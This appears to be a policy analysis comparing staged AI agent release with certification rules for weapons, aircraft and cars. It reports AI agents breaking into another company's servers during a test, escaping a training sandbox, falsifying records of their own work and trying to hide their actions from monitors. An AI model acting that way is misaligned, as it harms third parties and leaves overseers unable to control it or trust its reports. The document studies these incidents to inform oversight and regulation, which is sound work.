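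Developers usually keep harm small by limiting the number of users. That works much better for a chatbot than for an agent, because the number of users does not limit what each copy of an agent can reach. The Hugging Face break-in came from a test with no users. Widening an agent's permissions in stages would limit harm better. A developer could start with simulated tools, then let the agent read real data, then let it make changes that a person can undo, and allow payments and messages to strangers last.

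The incidents of 2026 most clearly broke the condition of visibility. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had entered another company's servers. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach after its first review had noticed nothing. Detection may also become harder. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had studied how to falsify the records of their own work, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. Many monitors depend on models reasoning in words a reader can follow, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may not reason this way.

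A company can withdraw a model within minutes, but that doesn't undo the harm the model has already done. By the time OpenAI closed the long-task model's public posting, other researchers had seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it. That leak was harmless, but a leak of customers' data would spread in the same way. Similarly, CrowdStrike quickly withdrew its faulty update, but this did not repair most of the computers that had already installed it.

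A limited release can meet all three conditions and still miss a fault, because a small group of users encounters few unusual situations. Suppose a harmful interaction occurs once in 100,000 tasks, and 50 employees each give an agent 20 tasks a day for two weeks. Across those 14,000 tasks, the chance that the fault occurs at least once is 13 per cent. With 500 employees it is 75 per cent, but if staff recognise only one occurrence in four, the chance that anyone notices the fault is 30 per cent. After a release to a million people who use the agent at the same rate, the fault would occur about 200 times a day.

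Some interactions between agents depend on how many are running. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests. They found each other because many were using the same service at the same time. Ten agents make 45 pairs that could affect each other, while 1,200 make about 720,000. A trial with ten agents would probably have shown each one failing hard exercises on its own. A developer who plans to run a great many copies of an agent at once needs to test many of them together, in simulated surroundings with full monitoring, before any of them uses a live system.

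### Who sees the failures

Limited release also depends on the company recognising a failure, taking it seriously and telling others who face the same risk. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit, since Anthropic searched its records though no victim had complained, and both companies published unflattering details. Their critics want more than voluntary reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents invented results, escaped from a test or did something their users had not wanted. METR wants companies to track all such incidents. It also wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the freedom to run the models and examine their training data.

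One investigator of the Hugging Face attack took a bleaker view in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If that is right, releasing in steps and learning from failures stops working when it matters most, because a capable enough system would either hide its failures or cause a first visible failure too large to recover from. The incidents do not prove this prediction. Some of the agents' attempts to hide were clumsy, and OpenAI could plainly see their intentions when it ran its monitors afterwards. But the possibility makes a good record from past limited releases weak evidence about a much more capable model.

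The public record may also be incomplete. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over inadequate testing and security. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. Most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. According to the complaint, an agent also escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Monitoring flagged the escape within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours before people stopped it. In August OpenAI had said that responders to its most severe alerts were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.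 If this alert was in that class, the response procedure failed even though the monitoring worked.

Anthropic has since given outsiders a closer view than the investigators at OpenAI got in six days with a fixed scope. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal access roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They may publish their findings on risks and incidents without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data. A team that stays can compare the incidents a company publishes with those it has recorded. In OpenAI's case, that comparison became public only through a lawsuit.

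## Certification rules: what is accepted in place of a whole-system test

Anthropic chose to give METR's staff access to its systems. Makers of weapons, aircraft and cars have less freedom, because laws and industry standards set out what they must show before a product enters service. The people who wrote those rules had to decide how much a good test result for a part should count towards approving the whole.

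### Weapons

The main American rule on testing weapons is the one in the U.S. Code that holds a major programme at low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. Low-rate production exists partly for the sake of this test, since it supplies testers with weapons like those that troops will receive. The law sets several conditions:

- The director of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, must approve the test plan and its funding in writing.
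- The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
- Computer modelling, simulation and analysis of design documents do not count as an operational test on their own.
- Before the Pentagon decides on full production, the director must report to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat.

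A weapon can do badly in its test and receive an unfavourable report from the director, and still go into full production, as long as Congress has received the report.

The law also lets the Pentagon put a weapon into service before the production decision, but the director must then report as soon as practicable. Congress added that provision in 2006, two years after the first missile-defence interceptors went into their silos. In 2017 it extended the production rule to each "element" of the missile defence system, but did not require a test of all the elements together. For ships and satellites, the U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the smallest quantity and pace that is feasible and preserves the production base. A navy that buys only a few ships of a class may therefore have ordered most of them before the test.

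In December 2025 Congress ordered a much wider exception, an alternative pathway for programmes that the defence secretary designates and new programmes covering software and some related hardware. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, these programmes are exempt from the initial operational test. The military services must instead collect data throughout a programme's life from components, prototypes and weapons already in use, and may include data from the manufacturer's tests. The director can see all the raw data and must judge whether it is sufficient, but may not demand a particular test or approve plans in advance.

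This suits software that changes every few weeks, because troops would soon stop using the version examined in a single large test. But the provision only recommends methods such as connecting real hardware to a simulation, "to the maximum extent practicable", and does not explicitly require anyone to run the complete weapon with its intended users. Whether the pathway replaces one whole-system test with many or with none depends on the services that run it. The defence secretary has three years to report on the results, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the draft defence bill for 2027, already has a section revising the pathway.

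### The cut at the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced DOT&E to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It estimates that the reorganization will save more than $300 million a year. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

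GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions before the memorandum, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office and Representative Donald Norcross (2026) gives the starting figure as 126, citing the same audit. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They also worried that the services might avoid operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes. The office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on that route.

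Hegseth justifies the change by the need for speed. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers waiting for a better weapon must fight with the old one, which is a real drawback of testing. The same article reports that the GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is weak reassurance after one year, because the office that would normally document such a case lost its staff.

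In Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025), Warren and Norcross warned that the cut to the Pentagon's test office put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. The claimed saving is 0.4 per cent of that sum. If both are annual figures, the cut saves money only if the extra waste from weaker oversight is less than 0.4 per cent of the spending.

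By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports from its public website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) reports that a defence official said adversaries could use AI tools to compile the weaknesses of American weapons from them. The reports on GMD make the concern plausible, but outsiders also used them to check official claims about the system's reliability.

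### Aircraft

Aviation authorities approve each type of aircraft as a whole and separately certify only a few major parts, such as engines. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also authorises instruments that meet a minimum standard, but this does not cover installation. The installer must still show that the instrument works in the particular aircraft. Authorities approve software only as part of the equipment and aircraft that use it.

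This became expensive when manufacturers replaced many single-purpose computers with a few shared ones, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. If one computer handles the displays, the fuel system and the brakes, a change to any of them could mean repeating the evidence for all three. DO-297, guidance that the standards organisation RTCA published in 2005, addresses this by letting applicants earn credit in stages:

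1. The supplier shows that the shared computer, with its operating system, does what its documents claim.
2. Each application's developer shows that the application works correctly on that computer.
3. An integrator runs the applications together, usually in a laboratory.
4. The aircraft manufacturer shows that the installed system works with the rest of the aircraft.

Further stages cover changes and reuse. An authority that has accepted a computer for one aircraft can accept much of the same evidence for the next. The supplier must state the conditions under which its claims are valid, and the new user must show that it meets them. A new aircraft still needs its own evidence for the fourth stage.

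Credit in stages depends on partitioning, which gives each application its own memory and processor time so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Multicore chips weakened that protection because programs running at the same time can delay each other through shared memory. Under FAA guidance issued in 2024, an applicant who shows that the chip keeps programs apart in both time and shared resources can test each program separately. Otherwise, the applicant must check each program's timing while all the others run in their final configuration. The amount of whole-system testing thus depends on how well the applicant has shown that the parts are isolated, which is a better basis than the supplier's reputation or the number of component tests.

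The manufacturer must also assess the aircraft's systems separately and in relation to each other, and then fly the aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX met the flight requirement but still had a fatal flaw.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added a software function called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push it down. In October 2018 and March 2019, on each of two airliners, faulty data from a single sensor measuring the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) activated MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

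Boeing's test pilots had flown the complete aircraft for more than a year before certification, which is the highest level of test described earlier. But flights with working sensors could not show what MCAS would do with a broken one. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that, to assess that danger, Boeing's engineers had simulated an unwanted MCAS activation by moving the tailplane directly, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not face the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that the same failure would set off. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

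Boeing also changed MCAS during flight testing in 2016, extending it to low speeds and raising its maximum tailplane movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the extension to low speeds. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers did not.

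In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries with members from the FAA and NASA, reported on the certification of the 737 Max. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2019) quotes its finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents that Boeing submitted. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel found those documents extensive and fragmented. Each group of reviewers had seen part of MCAS, but nobody had traced a sensor failure through the software, the tailplane, the alarms and the crew's response.

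The repair combined new software with the missing analysis. The FAA (2022) lists the reliance on one sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the tailplane as its first three safety issues. The new software compares two sensors, acts once per event, and never moves the tailplane further than pilots can counteract with the control column. Boeing also had to explain how its hazard assessment, which started from the whole aircraft, fitted with its failure analysis, which started from the parts. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that an expert board accepted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020. Those months of analysis identified the combinations of failures that were worth simulating, which further routine flying could not have done.

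### Cars

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it, though it is not a law. Many suppliers develop a part before they know which car it will go into. Under the standard, such a part is a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a use for the part, works out the resulting safety requirements, and develops and tests the part against them. It then supplies the part with a list of its assumptions, and the company that builds the part into a vehicle must confirm each one.

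Suppose a chip controls power steering, and the steering becomes dangerous if a fault lasts more than 50 milliseconds. The chip's maker guarantees that the chip will detect and report its own faults within 10 milliseconds. The maker assumes that another circuit will cut the motor's power within 30 milliseconds of the warning, for a total of 40. If the carmaker's circuit takes 45, the assumption fails and the total is 55, which is over the limit. The carmaker can then change the circuit, ask for a faster chip, or show that the longer delay is harmless in this car.

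Confirming the assumptions catches a mismatch only if somebody wrote down the assumption involved. ISO 26262 therefore also requires tests at each stage of integration (hardware with software, parts into the system, and the system into the vehicle), followed by a check of the safety goals on the vehicle itself. A supplier's certificate from a private assessor may reduce the work on the part, but all of these steps are still required.

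The standard also accepts a record of past use as evidence for a part that stays essentially unchanged in the same kind of use. For the highest of its four risk grades, the record must include about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. This supports an incident rate below one in a billion hours at 70 per cent confidence, whereas the earlier figure of 3 billion hours was for 95 per cent confidence. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would reach that 1.2 billion total in three years. Few other industries have enough identical copies in use to collect such a record.

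### AI models and AI systems

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A model is a component, and it becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Act gives duties to the makers of each, but there is a small gap between the two sets of duties.

The EU requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, including by simulated attack, and to reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. The Code's safety chapter covers models rather than systems, but recognises that the software around a model affects its dangers. Signatories undertake to test a model with the tools and supporting software they expect it to have in use. In deciding what to include, they must consider the systems they plan to build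 and, if they cannot rule out similar uses of their own model, known systems built on similar models. They must also justify releasing the model and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

That is close to a contract with its assumptions written down, though it cannot cover every customer's own configuration.

The Act's duties on systems apply mainly to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. From December 2027, providers must test these systems before putting them on the market and assess them again after a substantial change. An agent that writes to a company's sales prospects would usually not be high-risk, so the Act would not require anyone to test the whole agent for safety, although its model may have passed demanding tests. This could easily be the case for HubSpot's Breeze.

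The newest American state laws focus on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

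California's law does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. A new harness around an unchanged model probably does not count as a modified model, so a release like OpenAI's dots might not need a new report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers models deployed externally and, where the risk is that a model evades oversight, some models deployed internally. The framework was already public when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A test is not an external release, and it is not clearly an internal deployment, so rules that apply at release can miss the riskiest configuration a company runs.

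### Safety cases

Some regulators ask for an argument instead of listing required tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require them of offshore operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes a claim, for example that a gas leak will not reach the living quarters, then divides it into smaller claims until each has its own evidence.

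In a modular safety case, each part has its own argument and list of assumptions, and a top-level argument connects them. European railway signalling has used this structure for years. A supplier writes one case for a product in general, another covers a type of installation, and a third covers the installation at a particular place. Each case passes on conditions that the next must satisfy. When a supplier changes the product, engineers can revise its case and recheck the conditions without rewriting everything. The method fails if engineers leave a condition off the list.

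Written safety arguments can also create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a hazard created by separate design changes over two decades. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. An official review in 2009 found the case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe.

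*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but its definition of developers excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. A modular case could cover these companies too, with the model's maker supplying one module and the product's maker another. The model maker's module would be difficult to write. Gupta and colleagues found that refusals in chat do not always carry over to a model with tools, so a claim that the model refuses harmful requests would be unsafe to pass on unless it named the harnesses in which it had been tested.

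In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. The case would cover the unfinished model, the sandbox, the shared services and the monitors, which together form a different system from the product. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to examine that combination as a whole. The case would also need to be revised regularly, because training changes the model, and a model late in a run may find a weakness that an earlier version could not. The rule's value would depend heavily on who reviews the case, because a company that writes and approves its own case while an expensive run waits is under the same kind of pressure as the managers of HealthCare.gov.

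### The rules compared

| Field | What is approved | What component evidence counts for | What must still be shown on the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons, standard route | Production beyond a low rate | Engineering decisions before the operational test; it cannot replace that test | A realistic field test by typical users, with a report to Congress, though no pass is required |
| US weapons, alternative pathway | No single milestone | Part of a continuous stream of data | Sufficient evidence of military effectiveness, with no explicit whole-weapon test |
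| Aircraft | The aircraft type, with separate certificates for engines | Credit in stages under DO-297, reusable on another aircraft within stated conditions | Operation of the installed system, safety of systems in relation to each other, and flight tests |
| Cars under ISO 26262 | No official approval under the standard itself | Evidence for the part, if the integrator confirms its assumptions | Integration tests up to the vehicle, and the safety goals on the vehicle |
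| EU general-purpose AI models | No approval; signatories of the Code report to the EU's AI Office | Most of the evidence, since the model is the regulated item | Under the Code, tests with expected tools and software, but not of each customer's system |
| EU high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 | The system, usually by its provider's own assessment | Information that the system's provider can use | Tests of the system for its intended purpose before sale |
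| Frontier AI in California | No approval; the developer publishes its framework and reports | Whatever the developer's framework provides | No prescribed test of the model or of products built on it |
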